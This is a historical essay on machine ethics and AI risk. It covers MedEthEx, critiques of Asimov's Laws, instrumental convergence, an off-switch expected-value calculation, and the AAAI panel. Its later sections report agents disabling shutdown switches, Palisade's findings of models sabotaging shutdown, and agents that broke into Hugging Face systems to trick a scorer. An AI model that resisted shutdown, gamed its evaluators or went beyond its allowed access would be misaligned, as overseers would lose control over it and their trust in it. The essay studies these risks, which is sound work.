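The Andersons and Chris Armen brought researchers in the field together at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in autumn 2005. The participants disagreed about where a machine's morals should come from. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted the machine to search the web for what people generally consider acceptable, because they thought imitating millions of people might be safer than obeying a few ethicists. In a journal issue on the subject the following year, Marcello Guarini described a neural network he had trained on cases of killing and letting die. Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues preferred formal logic, because they could use it to prove that a robot would take only permitted actions. Such a proof, like Gordon's, covers only what is in the formal description.

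In 2007 the Andersons set out a programme for machine ethics, using a distinction from the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designer followed ethical principles, as when a cash machine gives out the right amount of money. An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from its own representation of ethical principles. The Andersons wanted explicit agents because these could justify their decisions and apply their principles to situations the designer had not foreseen.

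The Andersons gave three reasons for working on machine ethics. First, machines could already do harm, and would soon be driving cars and carrying weapons. Second, the work might improve ethics itself by forcing philosophers to be precise. Third, society might stop AI research if researchers could not build in safeguards, and here the Andersons cited *R.U.R.*, HAL and *The Matrix* as examples of machines without morals in popular culture. They offered machine ethics as a more realistic answer than Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research.

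Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen brought these debates to a wider audience in their book *Moral Machines* (2008). They distinguished top-down methods, which give a machine principles such as Asimov's, from bottom-up methods, which let it learn from experience, and thought that a capable moral machine would need both. They also thought that a machine could have "functional morality", some ability to assess the moral aspects of its own actions, long before it had a human-like mind.

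### The medical adviser and its scores

*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presented a working example of a machine that used an ethical principle. The program advised health workers on a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program weighs three standard duties in medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Each is a "prima facie" duty, meaning it is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. Each of the two possible actions receives a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

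Suppose that a man has an infection that will probably kill him, and he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it. A relative once died shortly after taking medicine, and he now believes that any medicine will kill him. The scores are then as follows:

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
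| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |

Accepting the refusal scores only +1 for autonomy because the patient is refusing out of an irrational fear. Trying again scores −1 rather than −2 because the health worker is only talking to the patient, not forcing the drug on him. The program subtracts the second column from the first and checks the result against its principle. It recommends trying again if the difference for autonomy is at least −2 and either the difference for harm is at least 1 or the difference for good is at least 3. In this case, it recommends trying again.

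If the man refuses because of a lifelong religious belief, his decision is fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +2 and the difference for autonomy falls to −3. The program then recommends that the health worker accept his decision, although the other scores have not changed and he will probably die.

The Andersons and Armen did not write this principle themselves. The program learned it by inductive logic programming, a method for finding logical rules that fit a set of examples:

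1. It started with the most general rule possible, that every action is preferable to every other.
2. The researchers gave it four cases with the correct action marked, and the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong answers.
3. It added conditions and alternatives until the rule covered all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

The scoring scheme allows only 18 cases, and the learned rule also gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. The Andersons believed nobody had stated this principle before, and took it as evidence that machines could help discover ethical principles.

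The result is modest. The researchers took the right answers from a discussion by two bioethicists and assumed that others in the field agreed. An ethicist could have written out all 18 cases on one page and found the same pattern. People also have to supply the scores, making most of the moral judgements in the process. If a nurse records the religious belief as an irrational fear, the program's advice changes. Still, unlike Weld and Etzioni's softbot, the program can let a large good outweigh a small violation. It can also explain its advice by citing the duties involved.

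The Andersons later put a version of the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how soon that harm could occur, and how much benefit the patient could lose. The robot recalculates its duties over time. It reminds the patient when doing so becomes preferable to not doing so, and emails the doctor only when the patient is at risk of harm or of losing considerable benefit.

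*Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, describes a rule that does not require the patient's refusal to be less than fully autonomous, though it assumes that the patient is a competent adult. The omission matters little when the robot only repeats a reminder, but more when it reports the patient to a doctor.

### Susan Anderson and "The Bicentennial Man"

Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) is about Andrew, a robot who spends two hundred years becoming more human. In one scene, two young men, for fun, order him to take himself apart. The Second Law compels him to obey, and he cannot fight them off because the First Law forbids him to hurt them.

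Susan Anderson (2007), in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, used the story to argue that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not a robot matters morally. If Andrew has moral standing, the Laws make him a slave and wrong him directly. For the case where he has none, she used Immanuel Kant's argument about animals. Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly but should treat them well anyway, because a person who is cruel to animals becomes cruel to people. Mistreating a robot that resembles a person as closely as Andrew does would give the bullies even more practice in cruelty. Anderson argued that people who share Kant's view that animals lack rights still have a reason to reject the Laws, though she did not endorse that view herself.

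The second half of the argument depends on the psychological claim that mistreating robots makes people treat one another worse, which the story cannot establish. Anderson also conceded that the Laws, strictly speaking, do not govern what humans may do. The scene therefore shows that a code for robots is incomplete without rules for people, which could forbid the bullying while leaving the Laws in place. Asimov's characters secure such a rule by persuading the legislature to restrict orders that harm robots.

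Anderson concluded that the field should begin with programs that give advice, like the medical program. A person still makes the decision, so nobody has to settle whether the machine deserves moral standing. This also makes the machine safer by limiting its autonomy, though less so if busy staff accept its advice without thinking about it.

### Hospital robots and self-rewriting machines

Machine ethicists and the Singularity Institute rarely answered each other directly. The Andersons' 2007 programme discussed Joy but cited nothing from the institute. The Andersons considered the worry that a machine might start out ethical and later turn selfish. They replied that evolution may have made people selfish because selfishness helped them survive, and that designers need not build that tendency into a machine. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2001, with his example of an AI that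 does not punch back.

Yudkowsky thought this still left the dangers of self-modification. The Andersons' robot did not face them, because its programmers fixed its principle when they designed the software. The Andersons also wanted machines to make no autonomous decisions in situations where ethicists disagreed. That limit is sensible for a robot in a care home, but it would be little help with a superintelligence, which would have to act on many questions that ethicists have never settled.

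The machine ethicists could find out when they were wrong by running the medical program on a new case and comparing its answer with an expert's. They published in peer-reviewed journals, and the National Science Foundation paid for some of the Andersons' work. The institute had nothing comparable to test, but it was studying a stage of AI at which it might no longer be possible to correct mistakes afterwards. Neither group could use much of the other's work, because the machine ethicists were scoring duties to help a robot make decisions such as when to call a nurse, while the institute was working on a theory of how a self-modifying AI could keep its goals stable.

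### Murphy and Woods's alternative laws

By 2009, Robin Murphy, who built rescue robots at Texas A&M University, was tired of hearing about Asimov's Three Laws. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of her rescue robotics centre, she recalled a researcher who told the press that his robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, including people. Then David Woods, an expert on automation failures at Ohio State University, texted her to read *Moral Machines* immediately because it had annoyed him so much. She drafted a response one Saturday morning, and the two published it in July 2009.

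Murphy and Woods objected that Asimov's Laws treat the robot as the one responsible for safety. Robots of the time could not reliably recognise a person, let alone work out what might harm one. In law a robot is a product, so after an accident the courts look for the people who built it, gave it instructions or failed to supervise it. Murphy and Woods therefore proposed three replacements:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
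2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and that this is consistent with the first two laws.

Murphy and Woods's first law departs furthest from Asimov, since it binds people rather than robots. They thought that robotics needed such a law. In 1995 a university team set out to have a car steer itself from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without getting all the permits, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas. Murphy and Woods recommended ordinary measures from aviation and medicine, such as checklists, safety officers and recorders that show what a robot was doing when something went wrong. They also advised designers to assume that a robot will lose its radio signal at some point and to decide beforehand what it should do then.

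Under the second law, a robot might ignore a hacker and ask a junior employee for a superior's approval. The third addresses a known cause of accidents, in which an automatic system suddenly hands control to a person who has not been following events. Murphy and Woods acknowledged that both laws require more capable robots, because recognising roles and judging when to hand over control are difficult. Their approach also assumes that someone competent can take control in time, although Wiener had warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for that.

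*Beyond Asimov* (2009), a post on Moral Machines, the companion blog to the book that had provoked Woods, directed readers to the article and reprinted its conclusions. Murphy reported that the hate mail had already started. The political scientist Peter Singer had reached a similar conclusion two months before Murphy and Woods in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009). He pointed out that armed forces paid for much of robotics and wanted some robots that could kill, so the ethics of the people behind the machines mattered more than the machines' own rules.

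### South Korea's charter and the UK's principles

Governments had also begun to take an interest. In 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it would draw up a charter of robot ethics, and its drafting team included a science fiction writer. The country expected household robots to become common, and the likely topics included safety, addiction to robots and sex with them. Robert Sawyer (2007) wrote in *Robot Ethics*, an editorial in *Science*, that the ministry had "established" the charter that year, but Brown still described it as a plan in 2012. Sawyer, a novelist, doubted that coded rules could govern complicated robots at all, and cited Williamson's "With Folded Hands" as a warning.

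In September 2010, two British research councils brought together experts from technology, law, the arts and social science, who wrote five principles of robotics with no legal force. The group discussed Asimov's Laws but regarded them as fictional devices that nobody could use in practice. Like Murphy and Woods, the group held humans responsible rather than robots, and its principles state that it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. Under the principles, designers must also make robots safe and secure and must not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable users. The first principle states that nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.

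## The argument that an AI needs no malice to be dangerous, 2002–2014

Under the British principles of 2010, designers should not build robots to kill people. By then, some writers on AI risk had spent years writing about a machine that such a rule would not cover, because its makers give it a harmless task and it kills people only as a by-product. Wiener's bottle factory and Minsky's mathematical machine were early examples of machines that do harm without being hostile. Between 2002 and 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed such examples into an argument that applies to almost any goal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also tried to stop readers from picturing AI as it appears in films, where the machine is usually an enemy.

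### Warnings against reasoning from stories

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about such risks. He also suspected that people judged them badly because films and novels could shape their sense of what is realistic, leading them to overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story. He called this "good-story bias". Few films show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, because it would be no fun to watch, but he thought this might be much more likely than heroes driving off an army of robots. He advised readers to give dull possibilities more credence and dramatic ones less.

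Bostrom said in which direction to correct for this bias, but not by how much. He presented the bias as a supposition and admitted that research on how people judge risks was ambiguous. Dullness also does not make a scenario probable. When he listed sudden ways for the world to end, roughly in order of likelihood, he put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. It came after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His example was much like Minsky's, except that the machine used up the whole solar system to solve its mathematical problem and killed the person who had posed it.

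Yudkowsky called the mistake "generalization from fictional evidence". He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and in 2007 he published the essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, which Read the Sequences reprints. He wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first asked about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They did not believe the films, but they used them as precedents. They would object that a very smart AI had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet.

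Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's point about dull extinctions but thought correcting for it was not enough. A story follows a single line of events and its author can never say "I don't know", whereas a forecaster has to assign probabilities to different possibilities. To show how unreadable a novel written that way would be, Yudkowsky parodied an adventure whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

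Yudkowsky also objected to letting films set the starting point of a discussion. Anyone who asks whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has already picked one future from an enormous number without the evidence to justify it. He put the missing evidence at 98 bits, an illustrative figure. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits single out one in about 3 × 10²⁹. Refuting the film does little to fix this, because people who agree that *The Matrix* is nonsense are still discussing who would win a war between humans and machines, and have not considered what kinds of mind somebody might build.

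Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. Somebody had cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

The warning is right about probabilities, since films about robot wars do not make such a war more likely, but stories can still be useful. "With Folded Hands" shows that a directive to guard people from harm permits things that whoever wrote the directive would hate, and readers can check this without believing the plot. The story is no evidence that anyone will build Williamson's humanoids. Yudkowsky's tiny smiling faces and Bostrom's paperclips, the best-known example in the subject, are also invented. Such examples can show what would follow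 if a machine had a certain goal, but showing that real machines will have goals of that kind takes a separate argument.

### Paperclips and a chess robot

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. People are rarely willing slaves, he wrote, but a superintelligence might serve humanity with no desire to rebel. It might also have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers create this machine by mistake, and it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

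The machine resists a change of goal because, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001, the change would work against its current goal. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom expected a machine that starts out friendly to stay friendly. He concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought that somebody would probably build it anyway, and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. He did not say what people should do if great care slowed development.

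Omohundro made the argument more general in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume the following year. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have "unless explicitly counteracted". In March 2008 he presented the paper in Memphis, after a talk on military robots whose speaker had suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro, in the transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), answered that chess robots could be harmful too. A carelessly designed one would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His reasoning has four steps:

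1. A system with a goal can change itself as well as the world. A better algorithm improves everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
2. A careless change might alter its goal and so, by its present standards, spoil its whole future. It therefore has a reason to study itself and to state its goal explicitly before changing anything.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles for ever. To avoid such losses, it will come to behave as if it maximised expected utility, which means giving every outcome a value, weighting the values by their probabilities and choosing the action with the highest total.
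4. A robot that is switched off wins no games, so it will protect itself. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will try to get more of them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its goal that took up too much storage. It might also adopt a desire for revenge so that others would believe its threats, a case he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. The wording of the goal also matters, because a chess robot told to maximise the number in its record of games won can increase that number directly and stop playing.

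He was less convincing about precautions. He said that if designers gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code, the system would try to get around it, perhaps by building another program to do the forbidden work. But if the revulsion is one of the system's values, his own argument implies that the system will protect it along with its other goals. His example works only if designers define the revulsion too narrowly, so that it covers the system's own code but not a new program.

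Years later, Omohundro's publisher promoted his work in the way Yudkowsky had warned against. *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* (Cision), a press release for a later paper, compared the danger to the plot of a *Terminator* film. *Taylor & Francis comic strip* (Omohundro, 2015) presented the publisher's comic about the chess robot, made to go with *Terminator Genisys*. A reader pointed out that Ambrose Bierce had written "Moxon's Master", about a chess-playing robot that kills its inventor, more than a century before. Someone replied to thank him and said they had not known the story. If that was Omohundro, as seems likely, he did not take his example from its closest fictional precedent.

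### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated two claims that are easily confused, and he developed both in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

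Bostrom's thesis contradicts Yudkowsky's early belief that enough intelligence would make a machine moral. Others still held similar views, and in 2008 Mark Waser called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". Bostrom answered that if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, learning moral facts would not change what a machine does. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the ability to understand them. Bostrom compared this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be very good at making plans.

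Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence makes the thesis easy to defend but also limits it. The thesis is only that a brilliant machine with a pointless goal is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom also noted that even if the thesis is true, giving a machine the goal its designers choose may be hard in practice.

His other claim, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because these improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discussed five such aims, which were surviving, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody would normally say that people have a drive to file tax returns, though most people file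 them because not filing would interfere with their other plans.

Bostrom attached conditions to each aim, which later summaries often omit. An agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something with the same goal does. Greater intelligence is not always worth the resources it uses, and a young sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on. Bostrom expected a superintelligence with no rivals to collect resources without limit, because it could send out self-copying space probes using very few resources. An agent that lacked such technology, or had equally powerful competitors, might not find this worthwhile.

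The two theses alone don't show that an AI would be dangerous. In a 2012 post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher observed that Bostrom also relied on an unstated thesis. Survival and resources are useful to nearly everyone, including charities, and people usually pursue them without hurting anybody. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires the assumption that the machine's best way of getting them will harm people. Whether it will depends on how powerful the machine is and what else it values.

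### The off switch as a calculation

Suppose that an agent expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps running and none if people stop it, and that the chance of their stopping it is 20 per cent. It can rule this out by disabling its off switch, but the effort means it will make 50 fewer paperclips. It can expect 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 paperclips if it leaves the switch alone and 1,000 − 50 = 950 if it disables it. The agent therefore disables the switch, even though its calculation includes no fear of death or dislike of people.

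In general, prevention pays whenever the chance of a stop, multiplied by what the agent would lose, exceeds the cost. Here the expected loss is 200 and the cost is 50, so the agent would resist even if the chance were only 6 per cent. But the answer can change with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 800 | 950 | Disable |
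| 20% chance that the goal is wrong and running does harm worth −1,000; people stop the agent only in that case | 800 | 800 − 200 − 50 = 550 | Leave alone |
| Same doubt about the goal, but people stop the agent at random | 0.8 × 600 = 480 | 600 − 50 = 550 | Disable |
| The agent counts only the first 100 paperclips | 80 | 100 − 50 = 50 | Leave alone |
| Penalty of 200 for interfering with the switch | 800 | 1,000 − 50 − 200 = 750 | Leave alone |
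| Same penalty, with 10,000 paperclips at stake | 8,000 | 10,000 − 50 − 200 = 9,750 | Disable |

The second and third rows concern an agent that, like the one Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, treats its stated goal as a guess about what people really want. This uncertainty leads it to accept being stopped only if it can learn something from the stop. If people intervene when the goal is wrong, resisting them gains nothing and does harm. If they intervene for no good reason, the agent again has a reason to resist. It will therefore start to resist once it is confident enough that it understands the matter better than the people who can switch it off.

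A short horizon helps because less is at stake. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a related result, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control its own shutdown. Scientific American describes a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee, and which therefore has a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Killing someone would normally take far more effort and risk than a cup of coffee is worth, so the example is plausible only if the robot is so capable that removing people takes almost no effort or risk.

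Bostrom made a similar point about an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. If it has a 20 per cent chance of being stopped, it can expect to make 25.6 on average, and it would not give up the equivalent of 50 paperclips to secure the rest. But if it could use extra resources without giving anything up, it could keep using them to check that it had made 32, because each check would slightly reduce the chance of a mistake.

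A fixed penalty for interfering with the switch stops working once the agent expects to gain more than the penalty by interfering. With 10,000 paperclips to gain, the penalty would have to exceed 1,950. A strict rule, like the constraints Weld and Etzioni gave their softbots, avoids this problem because no number of paperclips can outweigh it. But, as with those constraints, somebody has to list every way of interfering. An agent with a rule against touching the switch might still persuade its operators not to use it.

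### Does anything maximise expected utility?

The calculation assumes that the agent compares expected totals. Omohundro thought that advanced systems would come to do this because inconsistent agents lose resources. Bostrom was more cautious. He noted that an agent loses little from its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them, and that it saves the effort of removing them. In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the argument fails because an agent can avoid exploitation without behaving as an expected utility maximiser.

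Omohundro's conclusion does not follow even if an agent is consistent. An agent can consistently value anything, including being switched off as soon as possible. It will protect itself only if it can achieve its goal better by running for longer, and the theorem Omohundro used does not imply that it has such a goal.

Thornley proposed to use this freedom by training an agent to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, but to prefer more paperclips to fewer among runs of equal length. Such an agent would not give up paperclips to disable its switch. If it runs for the full time, disabling the switch leaves it with 950 paperclips instead of 1,000, and it doesn't count the longer run itself as a gain. In 2024 he and several colleagues trained small agents in simple grid worlds to choose in roughly this way. Nobody knows whether these preferences would survive in a much more capable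 system, but the proposal shows that a competent agent need not resist being switched off.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. More computing power would let the program look further ahead, but it would never discover that someone might unplug it. This is a good answer to worries about a program like Deep Blue, but it is less helpful for a robot or software agent that makes plans about the physical world or a computer network, because such a system can reason about its off switch. Omohundro's chess robot is of this second kind, though his choice of chess as the example made it easy to confuse with an ordinary chess program.

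Defenders of the argument can also drop the assumption that the system maximises exactly. A system that makes plans, notices that an interruption would spoil them, and gives this some weight in its decisions will sometimes act to avoid the interruption. This claim is weaker than Omohundro's and leaves open how often that will happen.

### Trained systems and the Hugging Face incident

Bostrom's claim that a wide range of goals would lead to the same intermediate aims was about possible goals, and developers do not pick from these at random. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a related argument, that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because so many possible goals would lead them to. They pointed out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always memorise their training examples and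 fail on new ones, since there are far more ways to do that than to learn the real pattern, yet in practice networks often learn the pattern.

Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals of some type doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. But training might produce the same behaviour in another way. If developers reward a system for completing long tasks, they also reward it for getting past obstacles, including interruptions. They can also reward it for accepting correction, so the outcome depends on which lesson it learns better.

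Early evidence is mixed. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of simple problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated the first of these results and found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They attributed the sabotage to ambiguous instructions rather than a wish to survive. Palisade later reported cases in which models interfered despite explicit instructions not to.

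In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how an automatic scorer would judge their work, so that they could trick it into passing them. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined partly out of a general inclination to help one another. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, added that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. These findings support the claim that a system can do serious harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal, without hostility to anyone. They do not show that most goals would have the same result or that the agents valued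 their own survival, and Bostrom's list of aims does not include helping other agents. The investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour.

### The dispute over power-seeking

Bostrom's list of useful aims led other researchers to a broader claim, that advanced AI will tend to seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this claim a mathematical form, proving that in certain simple environments, for most possible goals, an agent does best by keeping a wide range of options available. A machine that has been switched off has hardly any options, so for most goals in such an environment, it does better by staying on.

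J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's version with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices it would be more likely than not to favour. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and prefer choices that allow more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, including gathering resources. Gallow concluded that instrumental reasoning at best weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe. His result applies to agents whose desires are unknown, so someone who knows that a machine wants as many paperclips as possible can still predict that it will want metal.

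Even the claim that an agent has reason to preserve its goals is in dispute. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent can drop its goal without being irrational, because it never neglects the means to a goal it has. Before the change, it may be doing all it should to achieve the goal. Afterwards, it no longer has the goal, so it can't be failing to pursue it.

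Bostrom's 2003 paper suggests a reply. Changing a goal is itself an action, and the agent decides whether to take it while it still wants paperclips. If it foresees that the change will lead to fewer paperclips, it has the same reason to avoid the change as to avoid wrecking its factory. This reply applies to a machine that evaluates changes to itself in this way, but not to a system whose goals drift during training or use without its choosing the change.

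In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that agents will seek power by default, but doubted how much it predicts. It is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A fleet of ships is more useful than a farm for exploring the ocean, but not for growing wheat. This problem shrinks as an agent comes closer to controlling everything, because it could then have both. Tarsney therefore thought the claim more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom's superintelligence without rivals is such an agent, unlike a program that shares the world with many others of similar ability.

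## Mainstream AI research takes up safety, 2008–2016

When Omohundro described his chess robot in Memphis in 2008, few established AI researchers discussed loss of control in public. That year Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up a panel to discuss it. He was president of the field's American society, by then called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The panel thought the danger was remote. By 2016, however, researchers at Google and OpenAI had published a list of safety problems for machine learning, and such work was receiving far more money and public attention.

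### The AAAI panel at Asilomar

Horvitz was responding largely to people outside the field. He said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement or assessment", because technologists were talking so much about intelligent machines. He compared some of their ideas to the Rapture. AAAI cited "anxieties" among scientists and the public in the panel's terms of reference, and asked members to separate myths from real possibilities.

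Fiction was one source of the anxieties. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report by the panel's two chairs, mentioned novels and films about robots escaping control, and a forthcoming film of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*.

The panel's 25 members, listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, included three researchers who had done technical work on Asimov's Laws: Oren Etzioni, Milind Tambe and Diana Spears, who had published her proofs about learning agents as Diana Gordon. After months of emails and calls, most of the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly for that association, but they noted that the biologists had met during a moratorium on a fast-moving technology,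 whereas AI researchers were openly disappointed with their own progress.

The panel worked in three groups. The group on pace, concerns and control reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion. Its members were sceptical that one would happen, or that there would be a singularity or a large-scale loss of control. They still wanted more research into how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could study how likely the different versions were.

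A second group, which dealt with the shorter term, recommended work on privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and passing control smoothly between machines and people. It also expected criminals to use AI eventually, for instance in malware that studied its victims over a long period, and wanted defences in place before then.

The third group considered ethics and law, including who should pay for damage that an autonomous system causes unexpectedly. It also worried about machines that appear to care about people. Horvitz had built such a program, which asked patients about their symptoms and told a mother it was sorry to hear about her child's diarrhoea. A doctor praised the idea and reported having no time to express such sympathy.

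The interim report contains the panel's conclusion about an intelligence explosion but no argument for it. The control group suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, yet some panelists thought nobody had defined those outcomes well enough to study. Members also disagreed about the odds. Panel member David McAllester wrote in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that computers would definitely outthink people one day, possibly within a couple of decades.

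Panel members presented their discussions at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The panel had hoped to calm the public, but it gave newspapers a new reason to write about machines taking over. Ten days later, a *New York Times* story accurately reported that the researchers mostly discounted superintelligence and thought HAL was a long way off, but its headline suggested the opposite. A photograph of a robot plugging itself in carried the caption "Servant now, master later?" The Computational Complexity post complained that the article read like bad science fiction.

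Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted their *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* in a book of essays on the singularity, but a full report never seems to have appeared.

### Deep learning, *Transcendence* and *Superintelligence*

Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about five years after the meeting, described a change of mood. In 2009 the panel saw no great urgency and found outsiders' warnings alarmist, but by the time of the slides a good fraction of AI researchers thought progress was accelerating dramatically.

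Selman's main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had written programs that could reason and plan but had to be told what was in front of them. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, started to supply the missing perception. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. By the end of 2013 the London company DeepMind had a program that learned to play several Atari video games from the picture and the score, and Google bought the company in January 2014.

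The basic ideas dated from the 1980s, and many researchers had abandoned them before faster computers and more data made them work. The panel's experts had not foreseen the next five years in their own field, so they were poorly placed to rule out later surprises, and their scepticism carries less weight. But better image recognition did not show that an intelligence explosion was coming. Selman listed common sense as an unsolved problem. His example was a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A reader knows at once that "it" means the table.

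On 1 May 2014, four well-known scientists took the argument to readers of The Independent (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). The occasion was *Transcendence*, a film released that April in which Johnny Depp plays a dying AI researcher whose mind is copied into a computer. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that this could be "our worst mistake in history". Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, but Stuart Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

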